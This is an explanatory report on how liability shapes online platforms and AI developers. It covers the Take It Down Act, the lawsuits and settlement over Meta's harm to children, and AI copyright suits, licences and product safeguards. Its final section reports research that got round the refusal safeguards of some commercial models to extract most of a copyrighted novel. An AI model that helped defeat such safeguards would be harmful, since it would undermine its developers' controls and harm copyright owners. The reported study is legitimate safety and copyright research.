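A valid request looks like a copyright notice. The victim identifies the picture, signs the request, gives contact details and states in good faith that they did not consent to its publication. The victim doesn't have to own the copyright, so someone photographed by another person has the same rights as someone who took the picture themselves.

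In other respects the two systems differ sharply:

- A copyright owner can sue a platform that ignores a notice. Under the Take It Down Act only the FTC can enforce the duty, with civil penalties that can exceed $50,000 for each violation.
- A copyright notice gives the uploader a right to reply, and the video may return. The Take It Down Act has no such procedure.
- The Act shields platforms that remove lawful pictures in good faith. A platform therefore risks a penalty if it wrongly refuses a request and nothing if it wrongly grants one.

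Digital rights groups expect people to abuse this imbalance to remove lawful material. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigned for years to make this kind of publication a crime, shared some of their doubts about the removal rules. Those doubts are reasonable, since people have abused copyright notices even though claimants face a weak penalty for lying.

So far there is evidence of how the Act is being enforced, but little on whether it helps victims. In May 2026, as the duty took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited victims to report any platform that missed the deadline. The number of complaints would help measure the Act's effect only if the FTC also published how many requests platforms received and how quickly they acted. Repeating the audit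 of X would be a better test. If X now removes pictures that users report as non-consensual as fast as those they report for copyright, the new duty is the obvious reason.

### Suing over design

Parents, school districts and states tried another way around Section 230, arguing that the design of social media apps had harmed children, whatever the posts contained. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, allowed claims over matters such as weak age checks and parental controls, but held that Section 230 barred others, including those over endless feeds and recommendation algorithms. In a later order, reproduced by FindLaw, she let much of the states' consumer protection case against Meta proceed because the allegation that Meta had misled the public about risks for years fell under state laws on deception.

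The first jury verdicts came in March 2026. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had endangered children and misled users, and imposed a $375 million penalty. The state had asked for about $2 billion (Leib 2026, *Meta hit with $375 million verdict in New Mexico child safety case*). The same week, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent towards a young woman who had used their apps compulsively as a child, and awarded her $6 million.

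In August, New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address the harm, including $420 million for treatment, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). He also ordered better detection of children under 13. But he refused to make Meta change its algorithms, citing Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Meta said it would appeal.

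Later that month California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, seeking about $200 billion in penalties. Eight days after the trial began, Meta settled with them and with nearly all the other states. The judge entered the agreement the same day.

| Case | Money | Changes to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | $6 million to one user, from Meta and Google | None ordered |
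| New Mexico | $375 million in penalties; $567 million for treatment and prevention | Better detection of under-13s; a limit of 90 hours a month for under-18s; no romantic or sexual chatbot conversations with minors |
| Settlement with the states | $12 billion over ten years, and about $5.3 billion more if rivals accept similar terms | Time limits, overnight blocks and other default settings for under-18s; age checks; an independent auditor |

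The guaranteed $12 billion comes to $1.2 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue. The states can spend it on youth programmes and mental health services, and it may do a lot of good as compensation. But Meta owes the same amount whether or not teenagers become better off, so the payments give it no continuing reason to make its apps safer. The wish to avoid another such settlement might.

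The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the product changes that Meta must make, including a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6am, both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts, stop notifications at night and during school, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and offer a feed without personalised recommendations. It must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content. These rules cover all users under 18 in the participating states, including those who never complained, so they meet the definition of a safer product if they work. Meta has six months to introduce them.

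Meta would pay the extra $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok, which were not defendants, adopted similar time limits, overnight blocks and age checks and contributed money of their own. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) justifies this condition on the ground that teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another. That is true, and it is also a commercial problem for whichever company restricts its app first. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, reports the criticism that the deal is regulatory capture, meaning that a company has shaped the rules for its own industry. Meta may equally have offered the money because it didn't expect to pay it. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reports that the judge questioned whether the condition would ever be met.

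*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) lists other objections. The settlement doesn't restrict infinite scroll, and the personalised feed stays on unless a teenager switches it off. The auditor can see internal data and report concerns to the states, but its recommendations don't bind Meta and the public probably won't see its reports. The Center for Digital Democracy (2026), a privacy group, adds that most of the protections depend on Meta's systems for identifying children. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the national deal was weaker than what his state had won in court.

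Courts had treated infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms as the features closest to publishing, and so as protected by Section 230. Meta gave up least where its legal risk was lowest, as the theory predicts. But these features probably also earn it the most money, so it would have fought hardest to keep them anyway.

Timing also makes it hard to tell how much the lawsuits influenced Meta. It introduced special accounts for teenagers, with some of the same protections, in September 2024, a year after the states sued. But Congress was also considering a children's online safety bill, and the press had covered leaked internal research since 2021. The lawsuits did produce information that the other pressures had not. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, the states relied heavily on internal research and messages that Meta had to hand over. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the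 October 2026 state suits against OpenAI include many claims similar to those against Meta.

### How much liability explains

The best evidence that liability changes a platform's behaviour comes from cases where little else varied. X responded to reports of the same kind of picture in one day or not at all, depending on which law the report cited. Meta agreed to nationwide default limits for teenagers during a trial that threatened it with very large penalties, after years in which Section 230 had made such trials unlikely. The case that liability alone produced Content ID is much weaker, because platforms built hate speech filters without facing the same liability, and Apple, which faced the same liability as Facebook, declined to scan its cloud storage for child abuse images.

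How a company responds to a legal threat seems to depend on whether it can comply at a reasonable cost. The Take It Down Act requires something specific that platforms can do, which is to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. FOSTA threatened website operators with prison but didn't specify what precautions would be enough, so closing a free service was the safest response. Napster had also closed because it couldn't filter well enough to satisfy the judge.

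These cases don't show how many people platforms would have protected without Section 230. Congress passed it when the industry was young, so there is no earlier period of ordinary liability to compare with, and a platform that feared defamation suits might have deleted lawful criticism as readily as lies. Researchers could use the Meta settlement to measure harm as well as effort. Its limits start at different times from any that YouTube or TikTok adopt, so researchers could compare teenagers' sleep and total screen time across the apps if the companies let them see the data.

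## Have copyright suits against AI companies ended in licences too?

Some have, mostly in music. In late 2025 Universal and Warner, two of the three major record companies, dropped suits against makers of AI song generators and licensed their catalogues to them. But Anthropic made the largest payment so far, $1.5 billion to authors and publishers, without getting a licence, and judges have yet to decide most of the other cases. *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (Information is Beautiful, 2026) lists more than 100 suits filed against AI companies by June 2026, most of them over copyright. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new AI copyright suits in that month.

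### How far the comparison with file sharing holds

After Anthropic settled, the New York Times quoted a description of the deal as generative AI's "Napster moment". Annemarie Bridy, the Google lawyer on the panel published by Rosenblatt and colleagues, thought the metaphor was poor because AI has a stronger fair use defence than file sharing had, produces new works and has many other uses. Two federal judges had just accepted that defence for AI training. Bridy works on Google's AI lawsuits, so this is also her employer's argument.

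Her point about fair use has weakened, because an appeals court has since rejected the defence for one AI product. Her point about general use may matter most when a judge chooses a remedy. Closing Napster took away a source of free music, but switching off ChatGPT over one publisher's articles would take it away from hundreds of millions of people who use it for other things. US judges weigh the public interest before granting an injunction. Suno only makes songs, so an injunction against it is a more believable threat. In the earlier licensing example, a likely injunction raised the fee.

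Bobby Rosenbloum worries about AI competing with the music itself. This competition is easiest to see on streaming services, most of which pool their royalties and divide them by share of plays. Suppose the pool is $100 million and one label has 300 million of a billion plays, so it receives $30 million. If AI songs add 250 million plays and the pool doesn't grow, the label's share drops from 30% to 24% and it loses $6 million.

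Gary Greenstein, another lawyer on the panel, pointed out that experienced licensors guard against this by counting only royalty-bearing music in the total. That protection depends on deciding how much AI a song can contain before it stops counting, which is hard when the labels' own artists use the same tools.

In this example the label loses money even if none of the AI songs resembles its recordings. Napster's users copied the labels' songs, but this loss comes from competition, which copyright does not normally forbid. Copyright owners therefore have to argue that the competition is unlawful because the developer copied their works to create it. Lawyers call this theory market dilution, and the two judges Bridy had in mind disagreed about it.

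### The rulings so far

| Case | Ruling on training | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Not fair use | Appeals court upheld the ruling in September 2026 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Fair use, but not for a library of pirated books | $1.5 billion settlement |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Fair use, on the evidence the authors offered | Trial judge ruled in June 2025 |
| New York Times, Authors Guild and others v. OpenAI | None yet | Both sides have asked for a decision without a trial |
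| Concord v. Anthropic (song lyrics) | None yet | Hearing in late October 2026 |
| Universal and Sony v. Suno | None yet | Final motions due in June 2027 |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich) | Infringement, because the models had memorised lyrics | Ruling of November 2025 |
| GEMA v. Suno (Munich) | Suno lost | Ruling of July 2026 |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (London) | Not decided | Ruling of November 2025 that the model holds no copies |

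Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built a search tool for lawyers, asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to Westlaw, the leading legal database, but Thomson Reuters refused to license a competitor. Ross then trained its tool on memos that a contractor had prepared from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. Like Veoh, Ross could not afford to keep litigating. It closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, four years before any judge ruled on fair use.

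On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from a group that favours broad access to published work, objects that the headnotes should never have had copyright. Copyright does not protect an idea that people can express in only a few ways, and a one-sentence statement of a legal rule may be such an idea.

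Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, takes the decision to mean that training is not fair use wherever a market in training licences exists or is emerging, which is probably too broad a reading. Ross's tool generated no text and competed directly with the product whose contents it used. The decision also binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, while most of the suits against chatbot makers are in New York and California. If other courts adopt Mills's reading, though, each new licence will weaken the next developer's defence.

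The New York case against OpenAI and Microsoft is the largest of these suits. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in November, with the record labels' trade body and the Hollywood writers' and actors' unions supporting the publishers and several library associations supporting OpenAI. The US government also backs OpenAI, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), which puts the number of works at stake at 10.8 million. If all of them qualified for statutory damages, even the ordinary minimum of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion.

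In California, music publishers have asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's replies (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). At the October hearing, Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in November a judge dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 other songs, though they may revise the complaint and try again.

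### Why Anthropic paid $1.5 billion

Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It also downloaded more than seven million book files from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge Alsup held that training a model on books and scanning purchased books were fair use, but that keeping the pirated files in a permanent library was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) singled out the ruling, among dozens of AI copyright cases, for making this distinction.

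Only three authors had brought the case. If they had owned ten of the books between them, the maximum award of $150,000 a book would have come to $1.5 million, a thousandth of what Anthropic eventually paid. In July Alsup allowed them to sue on behalf of other copyright owners whose books were in two of the pirate libraries, provided the owners had registered their copyrights in time. Anthropic agreed to settle less than six weeks later. The final list of works covered contained about 482,000 titles.

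| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200 (the infringer had no reason to suspect it) | $96 million |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| About $3,100 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (wilful infringement) | $72.4 billion |

Alsup had already rejected Anthropic's main defence for the pirated library, so the coming trial would mostly have been about the size of the award. Suppose Anthropic expected the jury to choose either the ordinary minimum or the ordinary maximum. The expected award equals the settlement when the chance of the maximum is

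(1.5 − 0.36) ÷ (14.5 − 0.36) ≈ 8%.

If the worse outcome was the full award for wilful infringement, the break-even chance falls to about 1.6%. Anthropic would have been rash to assume a lower risk, because juries have made large awards in such cases. The smallest of the three awards against Jammie Thomas-Rasset was $9,250 a song, and the jury in the *Cox* case awarded almost $100,000 a work. At $9,250 a book, Anthropic would have owed $4.5 billion. A losing defendant that wants to delay payment during an appeal usually also has to post a bond for the whole sum.

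The authors had reasons to accept much less than the maximum. Anthropic had asked an appeals court to undo the decision that let them sue as a group, and a win would have reduced the case to three plaintiffs again. It had also just raised $13 billion from investors, so it could not have paid a $72 billion award. The damages it could not pay added little to what the authors could realistically expect, for the reasons Shavell gave about judgment-proof companies.

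Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to be released from claims over its past copying of the listed books. Mills dates the court's approval of the settlement to July 2026. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but not the models it had already trained. The deal did not permit it to train on the books in future, and authors remained free to sue over what Claude writes. In substance, the payment was compensation for a past wrong, like an accident settlement.

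The ruling also doesn't push developers towards licences for books. A second-hand copy may cost $10, and under Alsup's reasoning a developer that buys and scans it can train on it without permission. Downloading books from pirate sites was the expensive mistake, and developers now have a strong reason to stop. But writers earn nothing when developers buy their books second-hand.

### Meta's win and the European cases

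Meta also took books from pirate libraries, and the 13 authors who sued it lost. Judge Chhabria thought the piracy could count against Meta, but the authors had offered no evidence on the points that mattered. They also failed to show that Meta's Llama models could reproduce their books. Clifford Chance notes that Meta's own expert could not extract more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. The authors had sued only for themselves, so other writers can still bring a better-prepared case.

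Meta also tried to license books, according to Chhabria's opinion. Its managers discussed spending up to $100 million, but found that publishers often didn't hold the necessary rights and that the authors who did had no organisation to sell on their behalf. After the question went to Mark Zuckerberg, the team used a pirate library instead. The transaction costs that Coase described seem to have mattered as much as the weakness of the legal threat.

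In the EU, by contrast, a 2019 directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out. Courts have so far taken this to include AI training, so owners can demand payment only if they opt out. Clifford Chance describes courts setting a demanding standard for doing so. An appeals court in Hamburg rejected an opt-out notice written in ordinary language because software could not have acted on it when the copying took place in 2021. A court in Amsterdam found that a website that blocked a few named AI crawlers had not opted out.

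GEMA, the society that collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, got round this problem by suing over memorisation. It showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce lyrics almost word for word, and the Munich court concluded that the models stored copies, which the exception for data mining does not allow. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reports GEMA's win against Suno the following July. GEMA already offers AI companies a licence for 30% of their net income, so it is suing in the hope of selling licences. It can also license work on behalf of many songwriters at once, which nobody could do for the authors Meta wanted to pay.

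In the English case, Getty dropped its claim over training because it could not show that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain. If the law that applies depends on where the computers are, developers can avoid some of the pressure from copyright suits by training in whichever country's law favours them most.

### Music

The three major record companies sued Suno in Boston and its rival Udio in New York on the same day in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Udio paid an undisclosed sum, obtained licences for Universal's recordings and songs, and promised a new subscription service trained on licensed music. It also switched off downloads at once, so that songs made on Udio would stay there. Subscribers who had paid for downloads were furious, and Udio gave them 48 hours to save their songs. Warner settled with Udio three weeks after Universal.

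Warner settled with Suno that November. A week earlier, investors had valued Suno at $2.45 billion, and its sales were reportedly running at about $200 million a year, so it had much more to share than Napster ever did. Suno agreed to release licensed models in 2026 and retire the old ones. Free users would be able to play and share their songs but not download them, and subscribers would get a monthly download allowance with the option to buy more. As part of the deal, Suno bought Songkick, Warner's concert listings service.

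Suno has largely done what it promised. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reports that the v6 models came out on 9 September 2026, and that Suno planned to retire all its earlier models the same day. Suno says it trained v6 from scratch on music from Warner, BMG and the distributor Believe, and on data about which of two versions of a song its users preferred. It says it used nothing from Universal or Sony, but Campbell reported that those labels dispute this. By the launch, Suno had also capped its subscribers' monthly downloads.

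These changes go further than a licence alone. If Suno's account is right, retiring the old models benefits every label and independent musician whose recordings went into them, including those who got no deal. The download limits also help people outside the contract, because a song that stays on Suno can't earn a share of Spotify's royalty pool. But subscribers can pay for more downloads, and session musicians who lose work to generated songs may lose more to v6, which Suno describes as more capable than the models it replaced. The musicians' union has sued Warner and Universal over the settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

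Universal has settled with Udio but not with Suno, perhaps because Udio agreed to keep songs inside its own service, while Suno still lets paying users download some. Universal seems inclined to block downloads rather than charge for them. It may also have asked Suno for more money than Warner did.

No court has yet ruled on fair use in the remaining music cases, though Tech Times expected a ruling in summer 2026. PayAuthors reports that on 30 October Judge Dennis Saylor set a deadline of 22 June 2027 for the motions that could decide the first Suno case. A ruling before the second half of 2027 is therefore unlikely.

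The labels have meanwhile increased the damages Suno could face. Their first suit covers 560 recordings, which puts the maximum for wilful infringement at $84 million, an amount a company of Suno's size could survive. Saylor would not let them add more works to that case, as PayAuthors reports, so they filed the second suit, where the maximum is about $9 billion. Suno has asked him to pause that case until he decides the first. Sony has done much the same in New York, where it filed a new suit over thousands of recordings after a judge refused to let it expand the original, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

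Whether an AI company settles depends a good deal on the number of works at issue. Anthropic paid to settle claims over 482,000 books, but it is still fighting the music publishers over 499 songs, where statutory damages could reach at most about $75 million.

Suno's defence has become harder in one respect. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno admitted taking training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free program for downloading online videos. Suno pleads fair use and copyright misuse, a defence against owners who use their copyrights to suppress competition.

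Suno, too, still faces lawsuits after settling with Warner. Music Business Worldwide lists suits by the Danish and Canadian songwriters' societies, and one by the publisher Round Hill Music for damages that it says could reach $1 billion. Round Hill says it does not intend to settle. The singer Jason Isbell and three other artists say that Suno exploited their names and likenesses. Suno has already built its product and now has to license music from one rights holder at a time while others sue.

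### News, books and film

Most of the news deals were with publishers that had not sued the developer. OpenAI licensed part of the Associated Press's archive in July 2023, five months before the New York Times sued it. It later signed deals with Axel Springer, the Financial Times, News Corp and others. In *AI Copyright Litigation v. Licensing*, a survey up to February 2025, Tulane law students Argyle, Bradley and colleagues interpret these deals as a response to the lawsuits and the bad publicity they brought. They cite reports that OpenAI pays the most prominent publishers more than $10 million a year. The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 while continuing to sue OpenAI.

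Book licences are rarer. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its non-fiction authors a three-year training licence at $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Microsoft. The fee is higher than the roughly $3,100 a book in the Anthropic settlement, which covered only past copying. With so few prices on record the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the settlement was not very different from what a willing buyer would pay.

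The most prominent film deal collapsed within four months. In December 2025 Disney agreed to let people use more than 200 of its characters in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for three years. Disney had not sued OpenAI, though it was suing the image generator Midjourney. Unusually for a licensor, Disney was also to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese DoNews column *奥特曼没实现的迪士尼梦，被张一鸣做了* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, before Disney had completed the investment. OpenAI said it was turning to robotics and world simulation, while insiders blamed Sora's heavy use of computing power.

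No court was involved in Sora's closure. Its owner no longer wanted to run it, even with the licence. Disney has since made deals with other companies. *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+* (Lang, 2026) describes a deal for short videos by fans, and *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that Adobe will help build AI models tailored to Disney's own properties.

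### What the developers were buying

| Deal | Had the owner sued this developer? | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock and OpenAI, 2021 | No | Pictures for training an image generator |
| Associated Press and OpenAI, 2023 | No | Access to part of the news archive |
| Lionsgate and Runway, 2024 | No | A custom video model trained on the studio's films |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | No | $5,000 a book for three years |
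| Authors and Anthropic, 2025 | Yes | $1.5 billion for past copying; no licence |
| Universal and Udio, 2025 | Yes | Payment, licences, no downloads |
| Warner and Suno, 2025 | Yes | Licences, new models, limited downloads |
| All three major labels and Klay, 2025 | No | A start-up's music model trained only on licensed songs |
| Disney and OpenAI, 2025 | No | Three-year character licence; ended when Sora closed |

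Copyright owners present the licences as proof that liability works. The music settlements support this claim, since Suno and Udio bought licences only after the labels sued. Many other developers bought licences from owners who hadn't sued them, though they may have been reacting to suits by others. But Shutterstock was supplying OpenAI before anyone had sued over generative AI, because OpenAI wanted a large, orderly collection of captioned pictures.

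A licence can also be read as insurance against an uncertain ruling, since a developer might prefer a known fee to a small risk of owing billions. The timing in music is consistent with this, as both sides settled long before a judge could decide. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said it was wrong to think of its partnerships as a way of acquiring training data, and described them as a basis for new products. An executive is unlikely to say during a lawsuit that the company is paying for protection, but his remark does suggest that the songs themselves were not the main thing Suno needed.

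If developers bought licences only as insurance against lawsuits, they should have stopped buying them, or paid less, after the fair use wins of June 2025. They kept signing deals, but this is weak evidence against the insurance explanation because the rulings were partial and most fees are secret. A clear win for OpenAI in New York would be a better test, and Rijo asks what it would mean for licensing. Payments to news publishers would probably shrink but not disappear, because publishers also sell paywalled articles and a daily supply of new ones that a chatbot can quote. A ruling that training is fair use would not oblige them to provide either.

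Licensing deals can also make later deals more expensive, because each one OpenAI signs helps to show that training licences are workable. The talent agency CAA and the Human Consent Foundation, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett, made that argument to Judge Stein. They declined to take a side, but Hendrix notes that the argument favours the publishers. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused, with good reason, to count lost training fees as harm. An owner can always claim to have lost the fee for the very use in dispute, which assumes that the use needed a licence.

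EFF, which filed a brief in support of OpenAI, argues that if developers needed licences to train, only the largest could afford them, and those companies would face less competition. The record partly supports this. Anthropic could afford a $1.5 billion settlement, while Ross went out of business before any judge had ruled on its defence. But Klay, a small company, obtained licences from all three major record labels before launching its product.

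Klay needed licences from only three companies to cover most popular recordings. A developer of a general language model would need permission from millions of writers, most of whom no organisation represents. Even a developer with plenty of money could fail to get it, as Meta did. For the largest developers, annual fees of $10 million per publisher are small compared with the cost of computing power, but a university or a start-up making a specialised model is less able to afford them. Societies like GEMA could make licensing easier by offering many owners' rights at a single price, though a fee of 30% of net income would still be a heavy cost for a new company.

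## What safeguards have copyright claims put into AI products, and whom do they protect?

Copyright claims have also led developers to clean their training data, train models to refuse some requests, check what models write against known texts, and mark generated songs so that software can recognise them. These safeguards mainly protect copyright owners whose works are easy to identify and who can afford to sue. A few help other people too, but the lawsuits have given developers a reason to hide what they train on.

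### Cleaning the training data

*Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), a study of song generators, notes that a model is more likely to reproduce something that appeared many times in its training data. Developers can reduce this risk by removing duplicates before training. OpenAI did so for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, before anyone had sued over an image generator, so the practice did not begin as a response to lawsuits. Removing duplicates also helps people who own no copyright, because a model can memorise a home address just as it can a poem.

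Removing a passage from a model's training data does not always stop the model from completing it word for word, according to *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). Deciding what to delete is also hard. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes screening a language model's data for signs of copyright, such as ISBNs and copyright notices. Flagging only the riskiest records caught 1.65% of the total, while a lower threshold would have removed 18.8%.

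Suno trained its v6 models from scratch after promising Warner that its models would be licensed. Anthropic's settlement with authors did not require it to retrain any models, but it had to certify that it had trained no deployed model on the pirated files, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

Some developers avoid unlicensed text from the start. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, spent two years collecting openly licensed and public domain text and trained two small models on it. Its paper *The Common Pile v0.1* reports that the models perform about as well as leading models given a similar amount of training on unlicensed text. This may not hold for the largest models, which need far more text.

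### Refusals, filters and watermarks

Other safeguards act while someone is using the product. For example, developers train models to refuse certain requests. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 refuse to recite long excerpts from copyrighted books when asked directly, although they still contain some of the text.

Microsoft sells a filter that works outside the model, comparing replies with a reference set of song lyrics, news articles, recipes and selected web pages (listed in Microsoft's *Protected material*). If a reply matches, the customer's product can block or revise it before the user sees it.

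The clearest legal undertaking to filter comes from the music publishers' suit against Anthropic. The publishers asked the court to make Anthropic keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics, and to bar it from training future models on unauthorised copies of their lyrics. The two sides agreed on the first request, and Judge Lee signed the agreement on 2 January 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) sets out what Anthropic must do:

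- It must keep the safeguards on its current models and apply similar ones to new models. It may change them if the changes don't materially weaken them.
- If the publishers report that lyrics are getting through, it must investigate and reply in writing, saying either how and when it will fix the problem or that it won't.
- It must accept the court's power to enforce the agreement.

Universal said that the publishers' deal with Anthropic effectively acknowledged the merits of their claims about Claude's output, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails in Anthropic AI dispute*. In the agreement, however, neither side admits anything. In March 2025 Judge Lee refused the publishers' request to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics, so Anthropic could go on using them at its own legal risk as long as Claude did not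 reproduce them. The safeguards cover copyrighted material in general, but only the publishers in the case can demand a written answer when the safeguards fail.

Filters also help Anthropic against the publishers' remaining claims. In October 2025 Lee let their claim of vicarious liability proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains the publishers' argument that Anthropic earns money each time a user requests their lyrics and again when Claude supplies them. The *Cox* ruling did not change vicarious liability, so Anthropic still benefits from showing that it filters out infringing replies.

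Famous characters get protection too, sometimes without a lawsuit. In September 2025 Disney demanded that Character.AI remove chatbots imitating Disney characters, and the company did. OpenAI released its Sora 2 video app the same month, and users filled it with videos of well-known cartoon characters. Within days OpenAI promised copyright owners more control over whether people could generate their characters. An illustrator whose character few people recognise would find it much harder to get similar protection.

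Music Business Worldwide reports that the music generator Suno has committed to fingerprinting and watermarking. Fingerprinting mainly helps owners who have supplied reference recordings. A watermark is an inaudible signal that the generator adds to a song so that software can later identify it as AI-made. Watermarks can help more widely, because a streaming service could use them to label generated songs or keep them out of its royalty pool.

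| Safeguard | Where it acts | What prompted it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Training data | Partly engineering; developers did it before the main lawsuits | Owners of widely copied works; people whose private details recur online |
| Training on licensed music | Training data | Suno's settlement with Warner | Owners whose recordings went into the old models |
| Refusals | The model's trained behaviour | Claims over reproduced text, alongside general safety training | Owners of works the model recognises |
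| Text-matching filter | Requests and replies | Customers' fear of claims; Anthropic's undertaking to the publishers | Owners whose works are in the reference set |
| Character blocks | Requests and finished pictures or videos | Letters and lawsuits from studios | Owners of famous characters |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | The finished song | Claims by the record labels and the deals that followed | Owners with reference recordings; for watermarks, streaming services and listeners |

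### Passing the duty to customers

Businesses that build products on AI models can also face copyright claims over those products' output. To reassure them, some sellers offer an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's legal losses. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend its business customers and pay any damages a court awards against them. Microsoft says the promise covers paid commercial services but not free or consumer ones.

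The customer has to earn this protection. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the conditions for businesses that build on OpenAI's models through its cloud service:

- The product must contain an instruction telling the model not to infringe copyright.
- The customer must test the product for copied material, deal with any significant copying and keep a report.
- If the product writes text, the customer must set the matching filter to block copied passages. For computer code, the customer can instead have the filter cite the matching source and then follow that source's licence.
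- Products that write text or code must also block jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

A customer that makes a claim must prove it met these conditions. If it shows text to users before the filter has finished checking, the promise doesn't cover passages that the filter flags afterwards. Products that generate pictures need to meet only the first two conditions, even though pictures of famous characters are an obvious copyright risk.

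Microsoft's indemnity, which covers only customers who use the filter, gives them a stronger reason to filter than the threat of a lawsuit alone does. If a hypothetical business expects copyright claims to cost it $10,000 a year and the filter would halve that, the filter saves it $5,000 without the indemnity and the full $10,000 with it, because Microsoft takes on the remaining risk. This incentive mattered because Microsoft's matching filters were off by default in November 2024, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*.

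Microsoft can also use the conditions to avoid paying. Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm that analyses the company's products and contracts, quotes an analyst who compared one clause to a "Get Out of Jail Free" card. The clause bars customers from giving the assistant material they have no right to use, and many won't know whether they have that right, particularly where fair use is unclear.

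### How much copyrighted text still comes out

The most detailed measurement is in *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. It measured how much of each book a model reproduced, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word. The results below are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

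| Model | Did the researchers have to defeat its safeguards? | Share of the book reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0%, after which it refused to continue |

The figures in the table are close to the worst cases. The researchers tried 11 books still in copyright, mostly ones that another model had memorised heavily in an earlier study, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the figures don't reliably rank the models. But the safeguards clearly mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced most of the novel on request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only after the researchers had got round its defences. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter even after they had got round its defences.

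Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet less than two months after Judge Lee signed its agreement with the publishers on lyrics. In one study, the model reproduced almost all of two copyrighted books after its safeguards were defeated. Novelists had no such agreement with Anthropic. The study did not test lyrics, so it cannot show whether the publishers' works were better protected.

All four companies received a warning in September 2025, but when the researchers checked again in December, their procedure still worked on some of the systems. More recent evidence is more limited. *HarmProfile* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok-4.1-fast answered a plain request for the lyrics of a Taylor Swift song with a long, partly garbled version, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

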